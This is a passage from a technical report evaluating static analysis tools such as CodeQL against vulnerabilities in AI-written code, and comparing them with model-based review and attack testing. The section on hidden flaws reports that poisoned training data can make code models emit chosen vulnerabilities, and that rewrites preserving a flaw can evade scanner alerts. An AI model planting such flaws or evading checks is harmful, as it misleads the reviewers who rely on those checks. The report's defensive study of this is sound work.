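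Firouzi and Ghafari state that 61% of CodeQL's results matched the labels, but the calculation above gives 68%, with 143 vulnerable answers and 589 safe ones classified correctly. They don't explain the difference. The recall and precision seem more reliable than the 61%, because they fit the paper's statement that CodeQL classified 80% of the answers as secure. If the 61% is right, CodeQL caught only about 108 of the 421 flaws, and 36% of the answers with a clean scan were vulnerable. Agreement is a poor measure here anyway, because a tool that classified every answer as secure would have matched 61% of the labels without finding any flaws.

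The reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was meant to provoke. An answer they labelled secure may have a different flaw, so more than 32% of the clean answers could have some flaw. CodeQL also often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those alerts were right. In practice, one of these alerts might have led a developer to read the code and notice the main flaw.

In one case, GPT-4o was asked for code that redirects a visitor to another address, but only within `example.com`. Its code compared the address with a pattern. An address that starts with `example.com@evil.com` may pass such a check, but a browser treats the part before the `@` as a user name and goes to `evil.com`. The model missed this flaw when it criticized its own code, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep reported it. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the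 problem and fixed it.

Semgrep caught more of the flaws than CodeQL, with a recall of 0.54, but its precision was only 0.52. Running both tools would catch an estimated 244 of the 421 flaws, or 58%, based on the paper's figures for answers that both flagged. About half of the flagged answers would be false alarms, and about 30% of the answers that neither tool flagged would still be vulnerable. Adding the second scanner therefore finds many more flaws but only slightly reduces the chance that an unflagged answer is vulnerable.

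These error rates come from short Python programs written by one model that has since been surpassed, so they won't carry over exactly to a current agent working in a large project. Still, a recall of 34% is within the range of 14% to 39% that CodeQL reached on published vulnerabilities in Java projects, most of which people wrote, so low recall doesn't seem to be peculiar to AI-written code.

### Weaknesses that produced no alerts

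An average recall can hide types of flaw that a scan never reports. Morkonda and colleagues looked for 12 CWEs in 567 Python answers, and CodeQL found no examples of six of them. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to look for those six:

| Weakness | CodeQL findings | GPT-4o findings |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 0 | 51 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong permissions on an important resource (CWE-732) | 0 | 9 |
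| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 0 | 16 |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 0 | 130 |
| Poorly protected passwords and other credentials (CWE-522) | 0 | 210 |

CodeQL had no query for three of the six weaknesses. These were probably unrestricted upload, missing authentication and poorly protected credentials, because the researchers had to take the severity ratings for those from another source.

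The lack of a query for dangerous file uploads, for example, is understandable, because the danger depends partly on what the server later does with the file. Most of the answers checked the file's extension, and some also cleaned its name, but none stored uploads in a separate folder where the server wouldn't run them. A query could look for a missing extension check, but it would be hard to determine from a query how the server treats the folder.

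The SQL injection result is more surprising, since CodeQL has a query for it and nine of the 81 tasks were designed to provoke it. CodeQL may have missed real flaws in answers that contained no source it recognised, but GPT-4o may also have reported flaws that weren't there. Morkonda and colleagues criticise some answers for using a parameterised command without also validating the input, although the parameterised command already prevents the injection. They also give one clear example of a real flaw, a program that inserted outside input directly into the SQL command.

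CodeQL found no unsafe loading, which may be correct. Morkonda and colleagues report that no answer used a dangerous function such as `yaml.load`, and that the models chose safe alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 20 findings. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so GPT-4o's findings are unconfirmed and can't be used to measure what CodeQL missed.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found similar gaps with newer models. They never detected unrestricted upload in the program designed to provoke it. Most of the findings in that program were path traversal. Missing authentication appeared only once, in a Go program by Gemini 2.0 Flash that showed a secret settings page to anyone who requested it. CodeQL also missed some cases of path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe loading in Go, so the researchers wrote a script to search for them.

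CodeQL may have caught a mistake even when the mistake's CWE number has no alerts, because researchers can file the same mistake under different numbers. Many models protect passwords with SHA-256, a hash function so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses. Morkonda and colleagues counted this as poorly protected credentials, a category in which CodeQL found nothing. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues recorded it as a risky cryptographic algorithm, CWE-327, which was one of their most common findings in Python. To check whether a scan covers a mistake, a reviewer should therefore run it on a small example of that mistake rather than rely on a list of CWE numbers.

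Other scanners have gaps too. Shahid and colleagues ran three tools on the same C and C++ answers. CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness, Snyk Code 10, and CodeShield, Meta's tool for filtering AI-written code, only 3. Even if several of CodeQL's labels describe the same alerts, its coverage was probably the widest. When the models were told to write secure code, CodeQL reported 29 types. The drop may partly be due to CodeQL having less code to analyse. Llama 2, for example, returned code for only 62 of the 84 tasks with the instruction, compared with 83 without it, and CodeQL couldn't analyse files that didn't compile.

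### Flaws that a solver found and CodeQL missed

*Broken by Default* reports by far the worst result for CodeQL. Blain and Noiseux tested it on 90 AI-written programs that they say a logic solver had proved vulnerable, and it flagged none. Five other tools flagged two between them, so all six missed the remaining 88 (97.8%). Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes the tool that found the 90 flaws, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

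Their tool, COBALT, first searches a program for suspicious patterns. It then describes each one as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. A typical example is this line of C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The program reserves memory for `n` whole numbers. Each normally takes 4 bytes, so it needs 4*n* bytes. COBALT assumes that the computer stores the result in 32 bits, which means that the count starts again from zero when it reaches 2³². Z3 can then find a value such as *n* = 2³⁰ + 1:

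$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program would reserve only 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then try to store more than a billion. The extra numbers would overwrite other data in memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the program.

The solver's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that anyone can attack a real program that contains the line. That depends on several facts outside the formula:

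- An attacker must be able to choose `n`. If the rest of the program always asks for 100 numbers, the dangerous value never occurs.
- No earlier check may reject large values. In a snippet, the caller that might contain such a check is missing.
- The computer must do the calculation in 32 bits. On most current servers, C would use 64 bits here, so the program would ask for about 4 gigabytes instead of 4 bytes. The request might fail, but the count wouldn't start again from zero.

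Blain and Noiseux tried to answer this objection by running seven selected examples, and six failed as predicted. In the memory tests, they wrote small programs that passed the solver's value straight to the flawed code, which confirms that the value causes a fault but not that an attacker could supply it. In one of the six, the fault was only a request for too much memory. The SQL injection example is more convincing because the attack extracted every record from a test database. In the seventh example, a path traversal flaw, Python blocked the attack.

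Blain and Noiseux's explanation for CodeQL's misses is also incomplete. They argue that it can't do the arithmetic needed to find an overflow when a program calculates how much memory to reserve. That is plausible for the 68 C programs in the set, but the other 22 were in Python, where ordinary integers grow as large as necessary and don't overflow. Either CodeQL missed those for some other reason, or the findings weren't real flaws.

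The 97.8% isn't a general miss rate either, because the test included only flaws that COBALT had found and left out any that COBALT missed but another tool caught. In the full set of 250 programs, which includes the 90, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 19. According to the paper's table, only 11 of those were among the 162 that COBALT flagged. The other eight could be false alarms or flaws that COBALT missed, and the paper doesn't establish which. CodeQL ran only on the 90 programs, so we don't know what it would have found in the rest.

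Blain and Noiseux also tested whether the models could recognise flaws in their own code. They gave 89 of the 90 programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This suggests that a separate review is worth trying, especially since telling the models to write secure code had lowered the rate of flagged programs only from 65% to 61%. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, as one of the five did.

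The C results are still a useful warning for reviewers. A function that reserves memory without checking the size may be harmless until a coding agent connects it to a web form that lets an attacker choose the size. CodeQL might then raise an alert, because some of its overflow queries follow data from untrusted sources, and the web form would be one. Blain and Noiseux tested only separate programs written for single prompts, so their study doesn't show whether this would happen. Until someone tests it, a team that accepts AI-written C or C++ should check memory-size calculations separately, even when the scan finds nothing.

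## New, unmodelled and disguised flaws

More queries and better library models would let CodeQL catch more of the flaws in these tests. But no improvement can make a scanner report every flaw in every program without ever raising a false alarm.

### Why no scanner can be exact

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can always answer a question about what other programs do when they run, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Whether an attacker can change a program's database command is a question of this kind. A version of the shop's search page that does some other work first shows why:

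```python
def search():
    term = request.args["q"]
    recount_stock()
    sql = "SELECT name FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

An attacker can exploit the last line only if the program reaches it, which never happens if `recount_stock` loops forever. An exact scanner would therefore have to work out whether `recount_stock` finishes. Because that function could contain any code, the scanner would need a method that works for every program, and Alan Turing proved that no such method exists.

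Under the theorem, a scanner can still be right about most programs, or make only one kind of error. A sound analysis allows for everything a program might do, so it misses no flaw of the type it looks for. A complete analysis raises no false alarms. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that every automatic tool must fail on some programs by running forever, missing flaws or raising false alarms.

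Soundness is valuable because, as Møller and Schwartzbach point out in *Static Program Analysis*, testing can't show the absence of errors, whereas a static analysis with the right approximations can cover every possible run of a program. A nearly sound check for SQL injection could flag every database call whose command isn't fixed text. It would catch the search page, but would also flag every harmless command that a program assembles from its own constants. CodeQL's security queries are more selective, so they miss some flaws, and they still raise some false alarms.

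### Behaviour that practical tools ignore

Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs made unsound choices on purpose. They call such a tool "soundy" if it allows for every possible behaviour of most language features but knowingly ignores some behaviour of a few difficult ones.

JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, is difficult to analyse. If the text isn't known until the program runs, a sound analysis has to assume that it could do anything, such as changing any variable or calling any function. Almost every later value might then be untrusted, so the analysis would produce huge numbers of intermediate results, take far longer and raise alerts throughout the program. A practical tool may instead assume that `eval` does nothing, unless the tool can work out the text in advance.

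An analysis that ignores some language features can have large gaps. Livshits and colleagues say that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely. They also warn that ignoring reflection, in which a program chooses code by name while it runs, would probably leave most of Eclipse out of an analysis. Many tools for C and C++ ignore some effects of arithmetic on memory addresses. GitHub says CodeQL faces a related difficulty because several variables can refer to the same object, so a change made through one also affects the others.

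Livshits and colleagues count security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable for a team looking for bugs, because each flaw the tool finds is useful even if it misses others, but less reasonable for a reviewer who treats a clean scan as permission to release. That reviewer needs to know what the tool ignores. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to state these omissions openly and measure how much they matter.

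### Four reasons for a missed flaw

The shop could have a flaw that CodeQL misses for any of these reasons:

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No query covers the type of flaw | A chat page puts a customer's word into a language model's system prompt, and the installed CodeQL is older than the query for this | A new query |
| A library has no model | The search term passes through `shoptext.tidy` on its way to the database | A row in a data file |
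| The flaw depends on what the shop intends | Any customer can open any invoice | A written rule for the shop, and a query that checks it |
| The behaviour depends on something outside the code | A setting on the server turns off the login check | An inspection of the running system |

An update can fix the first two problems for everyone. The other two need information that GitHub doesn't have.

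For the login check, the shop's code might look like this:

```python
if os.environ.get("REQUIRE_LOGIN") == "yes":
    check_login()
```

The first line reads a setting from the server. The code database records that `check_login` runs only under this condition, but it doesn't contain the setting's value. The same code is safe on a server where the value is "yes" and unsafe on one where somebody forgot to set it.

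A scanner can read settings that are stored in a project's files. GitHub's *Missing function level access control* describes C# websites that use a file named `Web.config`, instead of the code, to define who may open a page. GitHub's *Module MissingFunctionLevelAccessControlQuery* shows that the query for missing access control imports a library for reading such files. But the scanner cannot read a setting that exists only on the production server.

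Reflection causes a similar problem:

```python
export = getattr(exporters, settings["format"])
export(order)
```

Here `getattr` looks up a function by name. If the setting is `csv`, the program calls `exporters.csv`. An analyser without access to the setting can treat the call as having no target, which hides any flaw in the export function. Or it can treat every function in `exporters` as a possible target, which may produce alerts about functions that the shop never uses.

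### The missing ownership check

The invoice page mentioned earlier has a flaw that depends on what the shop intends:

```python
@app.get("/invoice/<int:number>")
@login_required
def invoice(number):
    inv = load_invoice(number)
    return show(inv)
```

A visitor has to log in, but a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address sees somebody else's invoice. To fix this, add `require_owner(inv, current_user)` between the last two lines, which stops the request if the invoice belongs to another customer.

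*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar example and points out that the unfixed handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. Suppose an accounting department runs the same program for its own staff, who are all supposed to see every invoice. The two code databases would be identical, so any query would give the same answer for both, either raising a false alarm for the accounting department or missing the flaw in the shop. A better query can't solve this, because the difference between the two cases isn't in the code.

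Real programs often contain clues to who should be allowed to see what. A column that records each invoice's customer suggests that customers should see only their own invoices, although it might exist just for sending reminders. Duarte and colleagues built a tool that has a language model infer such rules from the code, one web address at a time. They tested it on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 applications written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it found 19. CodeQL, running its extended suite, and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts on the vulnerable versions. These findings show that a reader can often guess the intended rule from the code. The inferred rules are still guesses, however, and a second model confirmed only 51% of everything the tool reported.

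CodeQL's zero reflects its queries more than its engine. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran all the CodeQL queries labelled with five access-control CWEs on JavaScript, TypeScript, Python and Java programs. They report that none of these queries checks who may use a particular object. CodeQL has such a query only for C#.

GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* describes a C# query that looks for web pages that accept an object's ID without any sign of an authorisation check. In GitHub's example, any visitor who guesses a comment's ID can edit the comment. The query accepts some general signs of a check, such as a comparison with the current user or a standard label that limits the page to administrators. Its precision rating is only "medium", so it isn't in the default suite.

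General signs work badly for projects with their own way of checking. In a 2024 report to GitHub titled *False positive*, the developer alensiljak described dozens of apparent false alarms from this query and the one for missing function level access control. The project used its own label, `[Function]`, to check each user's permissions. The reply on GitHub said that it was hard to see how general rules could recognise such a system, and that the developer would have to dismiss the alerts. The query can also miss a flaw when a page has a standard check that is the wrong one for the object it returns.

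### Turning the shop's rule into a query

Once someone states the shop's rule, a query can enforce it. If every function that loads an invoice must also call `require_owner`, one line of Datalog finds the exceptions:

```
alert(F) :- calls(F, load_invoice), not calls(F, require_owner).
```

GitHub runs a query much like this on its own main program, which is written in Ruby. Other programs use the site through the endpoints of its public REST API, and the company requires each endpoint to call a method named `control_access`. The query lists the endpoints whose code doesn't contain that call. It exempts four groups of endpoints that don't need it, including those for administrators and staff. When a pull request adds an endpoint without the call, the developer and the reviewer see a comment, but the CodeQL check still passes.

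This works because GitHub requires everyone to use one method. Yang and colleagues list several other ways to control access. A program can compare the owner with the current user, load only the user's own rows, check a parent object such as a project, or restrict a whole group of pages to administrators. If parts of the shop used different methods, the Datalog rule would flag many safe pages. A team that wants to check an agent's work this way should therefore first tell the agent to use `load_invoice` and `require_owner` everywhere.

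The rule also has a weakness, since it is satisfied by any call to `require_owner`, even one that checks the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues show how common such mistakes are. In October and November 2026, they searched 57 popular open source applications and found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws, each of which they confirmed with a working attack:

| Problem | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The check is about the wrong object | 41 |
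| There is no check | 40 |
| The check trusts an identity that the request supplies | 12 |
| A failed check doesn't stop the request | 9 |
| The check asks for too weak a permission | 5 |
| The check covers only some of the requested objects | 4 |
| The request can rewrite who owns a record | 1 |

Only 40 of the 112 flaws had no authorisation check. In one of the others, the program checked whether the user could delete an access token, but treated that user as the token's owner instead of looking up the real one. Everyone passed the check, so any user who learned the ID of another person's token could delete it. When Yang and colleagues showed a language model this code and asked it to find authorisation flaws, it found none, presumably because the check looks right.

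A stricter query can follow the invoice itself and require that it reach the check:

```ql
import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow

predicate callTo(DataFlow::CallCfgNode call, string name) {
  call.getFunction().asExpr().(Name).getId() = name
}

from DataFlow::CallCfgNode load
where
  callTo(load, "load_invoice") and
  not exists(DataFlow::CallCfgNode check |
    callTo(check, "require_owner") and
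    DataFlow::localFlow(load, check.getArg(0))
  )
select load, "No ownership check receives this invoice."
```

`localFlow` follows the invoice within the function, so the query ignores a call to `require_owner` that receives some other invoice. The two versions would treat these functions differently:

| What the function does | Flawed? | Datalog rule | Stricter query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads an invoice, checks its owner and shows it | no | no alert | no alert |
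| Loads an invoice and shows it | yes | alert | alert |
| Loads two invoices, checks one and shows the other | yes | no alert | alert |
| Emails the invoice, then checks its owner | yes | no alert | no alert |
| Reads the invoice table without `load_invoice` | yes | no alert | no alert |
| Adds up all invoices for the shop's accounts each night | no | alert | alert |

The team could improve the query further by using the control flow graph to test whether the check comes before the email, adding a rule that forbids direct access to the invoice table, and exempting the nightly job. But someone has to think of each case first. GitHub's security engineers had this problem when they looked for code that might check one object and then use another. They judged that a query covering every dangerous case would be hard to write, so they wrote a rough one and reviewed the results by hand.

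QLCoder's failures with missing authorisation suggest that writing these rules is hard to automate. The shop's owner can supply the missing information in one sentence, so a hand-written query looks like the better option there.

### What counts as a new flaw

CodeQL can find a flaw in new code if the flaw follows an old pattern. For example, an agent might write a search page that joins the customer's words to a database command. CodeQL can find this flaw even if those words pass through ten functions that nobody has combined before, provided that CodeQL can follow each step.

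A new pattern is one that no query describes yet, though security experts may already know it. Access-control failures have ranked first on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks, since 2021, but CodeQL still has no general query for the kind of flaw on the shop's invoice page. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the installed queries and library models cover a pattern.

It has not been established whether AI-written code contains more new flaw patterns than code written by people. Like Firouzi and Ghafari, Morkonda and colleagues looked only for weaknesses chosen in advance, and this design can't reveal types of flaw that aren't on the list. Morkonda and colleagues' list of 12 CWEs doesn't even include CWE-639, which covers missing ownership checks. In a better test, experts would read programs written by models and by people for the same tasks, without a list, and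 then count the flaws that no existing query describes.

Without measurements, it is unclear whether a scanner's recall on human-written code carries over to an agent's work. Models learn from existing code and can repeat its mistakes, as the chatbots did with the path traversal flaw, and CodeQL is well suited to finding old mistakes. But agents can also adopt new libraries before anyone has modelled them, and they may not know a company's unwritten rules, such as who may see an invoice. An experienced employee might add the ownership check without being asked, while an agent that has seen only the task description might leave it out.

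### Flaws that an author hides

An author may also leave a flaw in a program deliberately and try to keep it from matching any query. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) examined 172 flows that CodeQL had detected. Ordinary-looking rewrites that kept the flaw removed the alert for 26.2% of them, while plain refactoring of the same code removed no alerts.

An outside contributor could plant a flaw, but a model can also produce planted flaws without the developer's knowledge. Morkonda and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could make code completion tools suggest vulnerabilities the attackers had chosen. They also cite work showing that a small amount of harmful training data can make vulnerable code much more likely.

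Recall figures measure how often CodeQL catches flaws that nobody tried to hide, so they don't apply to an author who intends harm and can choose a flaw that it misses. On the code that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled, a clean scan multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by about 0.74. If an author could always avoid an alert, recall would be zero, and at the same false-alarm rate a clean scan would multiply the odds by about 1.12. A flaw would be slightly more likely after a clean scan because the scanner would still wrongly flag some safe programs but none of the harmful ones.

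Few authors could avoid every alert, so the real figure should be lower. Still, the scan tests for mistakes, and a clean result gives only weak assurance against an author who intends harm.

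## Checks to add before release

A CodeQL scan can't determine whether a safety check works, how the program behaves with its production settings, or who should see which data. To investigate these questions, a team can review the code with a language model, run and attack the program, and ask people who know the business to review its design. Each of these checks takes more resources than a query and is prone to its own kinds of errors.

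### Review by a language model

A language model can consider what a piece of code is supposed to achieve and notice when it fails. Suppose the shop's login page sends customers back to the page they came from:

```python
target = request.args["next"]
if not target.startswith("/") or target.startswith("//"):
    abort(400)
return redirect(unquote(target))
```

The check is meant to keep customers on the shop's site by accepting only addresses that begin with a single slash, but `unquote` decodes the address after the check. A `target` of `/%2Fevil.com` therefore passes the check and then becomes `//evil.com`, which takes the browser to `evil.com`. A taint query that treats the check as a barrier misses this flaw, while one that ignores the check catches it but also flags programs that avoid this flaw by decoding the address first.

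OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake and gives a real case, CVE-2024-29041 in Express, a JavaScript web framework. Codex Security is the company's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. It starts from the repository and what the program is meant to do, then tests its suspicions by running small pieces of the code in isolation. OpenAI gives three reasons for not starting from a static-analysis report:

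- The agent might spend too much of its effort where the scanner has already looked.
- Alerts contain assumptions about which checks make data safe, and the agent might just confirm or dismiss them instead of investigating.
- OpenAI couldn't easily tell which flaws the agent had found by itself, which it needs to know to improve the system.

The last reason matters more to OpenAI than to its customers. The other two are good reasons to hide CodeQL's alerts from the model during its first review, but not to stop running CodeQL. OpenAI itself recommends static analysis for enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns. The post gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much the approach helps.

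GitHub's researchers also use models this way. Stubbings (2026), in *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, credits the finds to an open source AI agent that follows targeted lists of tasks. As with Semmle's CVEs, the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many the agent missed.

### How models compare with static tools

Li and colleagues ran general coding agents and static tools on the same 265 known flaws, then on 24 current projects or parts of projects. The totals below combine their figures for C, C++ and Java:

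| Tool | Known flaws found, C and C++ | Known flaws found, Java | Reports on current projects | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 131 | 79% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 44 | 20% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 6,874 | 85% of 829 sampled |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 369 | 93% |

The agents found far more of the known flaws than CodeQL, which found very few that the model-based tools missed. Specialised detectors built around language models did much worse than the general agents on C and C++. With GPT-5.4, the detector RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 flaws and KNighter found none.

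The agents' lead may be smaller on new code. The known flaws were already public, so the models may have read about them during training. Each run also looked for a specified type of weakness, whereas a release review has to consider many. Codex itself judged most of the reports on current projects, so the gap between its 20% and Claude Code's 79% still needs an independent check.

CodeQL does better when measured by the number of correct reports on current projects. Codex labeled 125 of the sampled CodeQL alerts correct, compared with 35 of its own reports and 28 of Claude Code's. More than half of the 125 concerned null pointers in gpac, and several alerts may share a cause. Still, an agent that stops after a few good reports may have missed other problems.

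The agents had particular trouble with long files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for functions that allocate memory but overlooked the project's own allocation function, `nlmsg_new`, so they missed a leak. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Claude Code's result on 50 memory leaks rose from 40 to 48, and Codex's rose from 34 to 45. A team that has already listed its functions for CodeQL's library models should give the agent the same list.

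On the current projects, Codex cost an average of $5.38 per run and Claude Code $9.67, and each took about 15 minutes. Those prices are for checking one type of weakness at a time. CodeQL took 21 minutes on average and had no model charge.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) also found that models did better than static tools, though on much smaller programs. The study used ten C# projects containing 63 flaws and gave each project to the models in a single prompt. GPT-4.1 had an average F1 score of 0.797, Mistral Large 0.753 and DeepSeek V3 0.750, compared with 0.546 for Snyk Code, 0.386 for CodeQL and 0.260 for SonarQube. But each project had only 3,500 to 5,500 characters, or a few pages of text, so the models never had to search for the relevant code. The flaws also included outdated libraries, which GitHub looks for with a separate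 tool from CodeQL. The models often gave the wrong line for a flaw, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of false alarms. Gnieciak and Szandala recommend using models for broad early checks and static tools for verification.

### GitHub's AI Scan

GitHub sells a model-based review called AI Scan. The version for pull requests became generally available on October 15, 2026, and a version for whole repositories entered public preview two weeks later. They cover different code:

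| | CodeQL | AI Scan for pull requests | AI Scan for repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code it examines | Supported languages | Changes in languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't cover | The default branch, including languages that CodeQL covers |
| When it runs | On pull requests and periodically | On each new commit in a pull request | When someone starts it |
| Same result on a second run | Yes, with the same database and queries | Not certain | Not certain |
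| Can block a merge | Yes | No | No, because it examines merged code |

Besides the PHP, shell scripts, Terraform files and Dockerfiles mentioned earlier, GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* lists JSP and Blazor, which are ways of building web pages in Java and C#. The scan sorts its findings into nine categories:

- String injection, such as SQL built from user input
- Weak cryptography
- Broken access control
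- Exposure of sensitive data
- Risky settings
- Authentication failures
- Data integrity failures, such as running untrusted content
- Server requests to addresses that an attacker chooses
- Supply chain risks, such as third-party components without a fixed version

These categories are narrower than they sound. GitHub's list for "broken access control" includes path traversal, open redirects and requests that another website can forge, but not missing ownership checks. The pull request scan would also skip the shop's invoice page because it is written in Python, which CodeQL covers. The repository scan could examine that page, but only after the merge. A developer can get a model-based review earlier by running `/security-review` in Copilot, which Pogorelec describes as a review of local changes.

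Findings from the pull request scan can't block a merge. This is a reasonable default because models raise false alarms, but a team has to make its own rule that someone must answer each finding before release.

A pull request may also have no AI findings because no scan ran. AI Scan skips pull requests from Dependabot and from forks, which are separate copies of a repository that outside contributors often use. It also produces no findings once the organisation has used up its AI credit budget. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* describes the preview that began in July, when the feature required CodeQL's default setup. The feature now runs even if CodeQL's analysis fails, so AI findings on a pull request don't prove that CodeQL has examined it.

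The repository scan has a fixed time budget and concentrates on the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), it leaves out problems that CodeQL already reports. Its alerts don't close automatically when a team merges a fix, so someone has to start another scan.

### Using a model to filter alerts

A model can also sort through alerts from a static tool. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of an alert that a careful reader can dismiss. A Java program stores a user's text in a table under one key and a fixed word under another, then uses the fixed word in an operating system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection because they don't keep track of which key holds which value.

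The researchers first used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test programs, about half of them flawed. At least one of four static tools raised an alert on 98.3% of the safe programs. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%. But when given the flawed programs, the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22.25%) as false alarms.

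The agent wrongly dismissed about 1% of SQL injections and 2% of command injections, but 77% of weak cryptography cases and 85% of weak hashing cases. An injection leaves a path the agent can follow, but to recognise weak cryptography it has to know which methods are unsafe, and it often treated these as poor practice rather than real flaws.

Xiong and Zhang also tested the agents on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, after a person had labelled 31 of them false and 19 correct. Converting four of the paper's results from percentages to counts shows how differently the agents behaved:

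| Agent and model | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Aider with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The totals vary slightly, apparently because some runs gave no verdict. The combination in the top row had the study's highest filtering rate, 93.3%, but dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. A release team should prefer one of the cautious combinations, even though it leaves more alerts to read.

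In a later test on 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real flaws. When the same model received all the relevant files in one prompt instead of searching the project, it removed only 8 of the 22 false alarms.

Filtering costs no more than 19 cents per case on average. A team can safely use it to decide which alerts to read first, but a person should confirm each dismissal before release, especially for cryptography, cookies and other settings.

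### Tests that run or attack the program

A test can reveal whether the invoice page protects its invoices, however the program makes that decision. Suppose invoice 1041 belongs to Ana. In this test, `login` is a helper that signs a customer in:

```python
def test_invoice_is_private(client, login):
    login("ben")
    assert client.get("/invoice/1041").status_code == 403
    login("ana")
    assert client.get("/invoice/1041").status_code == 200
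```

The code 403 means the server refused the request, and 200 means the request succeeded. The test needs both requests because a page that refused everyone would pass a test that made only the first. If the team adds a request from someone who hasn't logged in and runs the test on a copy of the service with production settings, the test can also detect a login check that a server setting has turned off.

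Tests take a lot of work to set up, since someone has to build the copy, create customers and invoices, and decide what should happen. They also cover only the requests that a person or tool tries. Fuzzing covers more by running a program on many automatically generated inputs, and it suits C and C++ code that calculates memory sizes. *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* (Morales, 2026) explains how to use an AI agent for fuzzing.

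In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked Python programs that had passed a static scan. They started with 1,355 samples from three security collections and set aside every file that Bandit or Semgrep flagged. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, then looked for flaws in the remaining files and tried to exploit them in isolated containers. They counted a flaw as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

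| Result | Files | Share of clean files |
|---|---|---|
| No findings from Bandit or Semgrep | 654 | 100% |
| The model suspected a flaw | 235 | 36% |
| Confirmed as exploitable | 83 | 12.69% |
| Confirmed or partly confirmed | 95 | 14.53% |

The attacks at least partly confirmed a flaw in about one in seven of the files that two popular scanners had marked clean. This is evidence that a clean result can hide exploitable code. It isn't an estimate for CodeQL, which the researchers didn't test. It also isn't an estimate for ordinary output from a coding assistant, because 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a collection of hand-picked programming tasks, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws.

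The same model proposed the flaws and judged the attacks, and no person checked its verdicts. Nearly half of the confirmed flaws involved excessive use of resources or predictable random numbers, which are easy to demonstrate but often do less harm than a stolen database. But the study may also have missed flaws, because the model never attacked the 419 files in which it suspected nothing. Six of the confirmed flaws were cases of missing authorisation, which neither scanner reported anywhere in the collection.

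The search and the attacks took 28.7 hours and 96.3 million tokens, so Pourleyli and colleagues recommend using attacks to test only selected suspicions. They also warn that a failed attack doesn't prove a program is safe, since an attack with a different input or in a different environment might succeed.

### Human review of design and permissions

The test for invoice 1041 assumes that Ben shouldn't see Ana's invoice. Someone who knows the shop has to supply that rule, preferably before the agent starts work. A short table is enough:

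| Page | Visitor | Customer | Accounts staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | yes | yes | yes |
| Invoice | no | own invoices only | all invoices |
| Refund | no | no | yes |

The team can test each cell of the table. The reviewer should also look for pages that the agent added but the table doesn't mention, and ask whether the shop needs them. A refund page might follow every rule in the table and still let one employee approve a refund to their own account. Queries and tests are unlikely to find this design mistake unless someone has thought of it.

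Manual review is the most time-consuming part of the process. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours examining 355 reports by hand, and Xiong and Zhang spent about 20 hours on 48 alerts, or roughly 25 minutes per item in both cases. At that rate, 100 alerts would take one person a full working week, not counting any review of the design.

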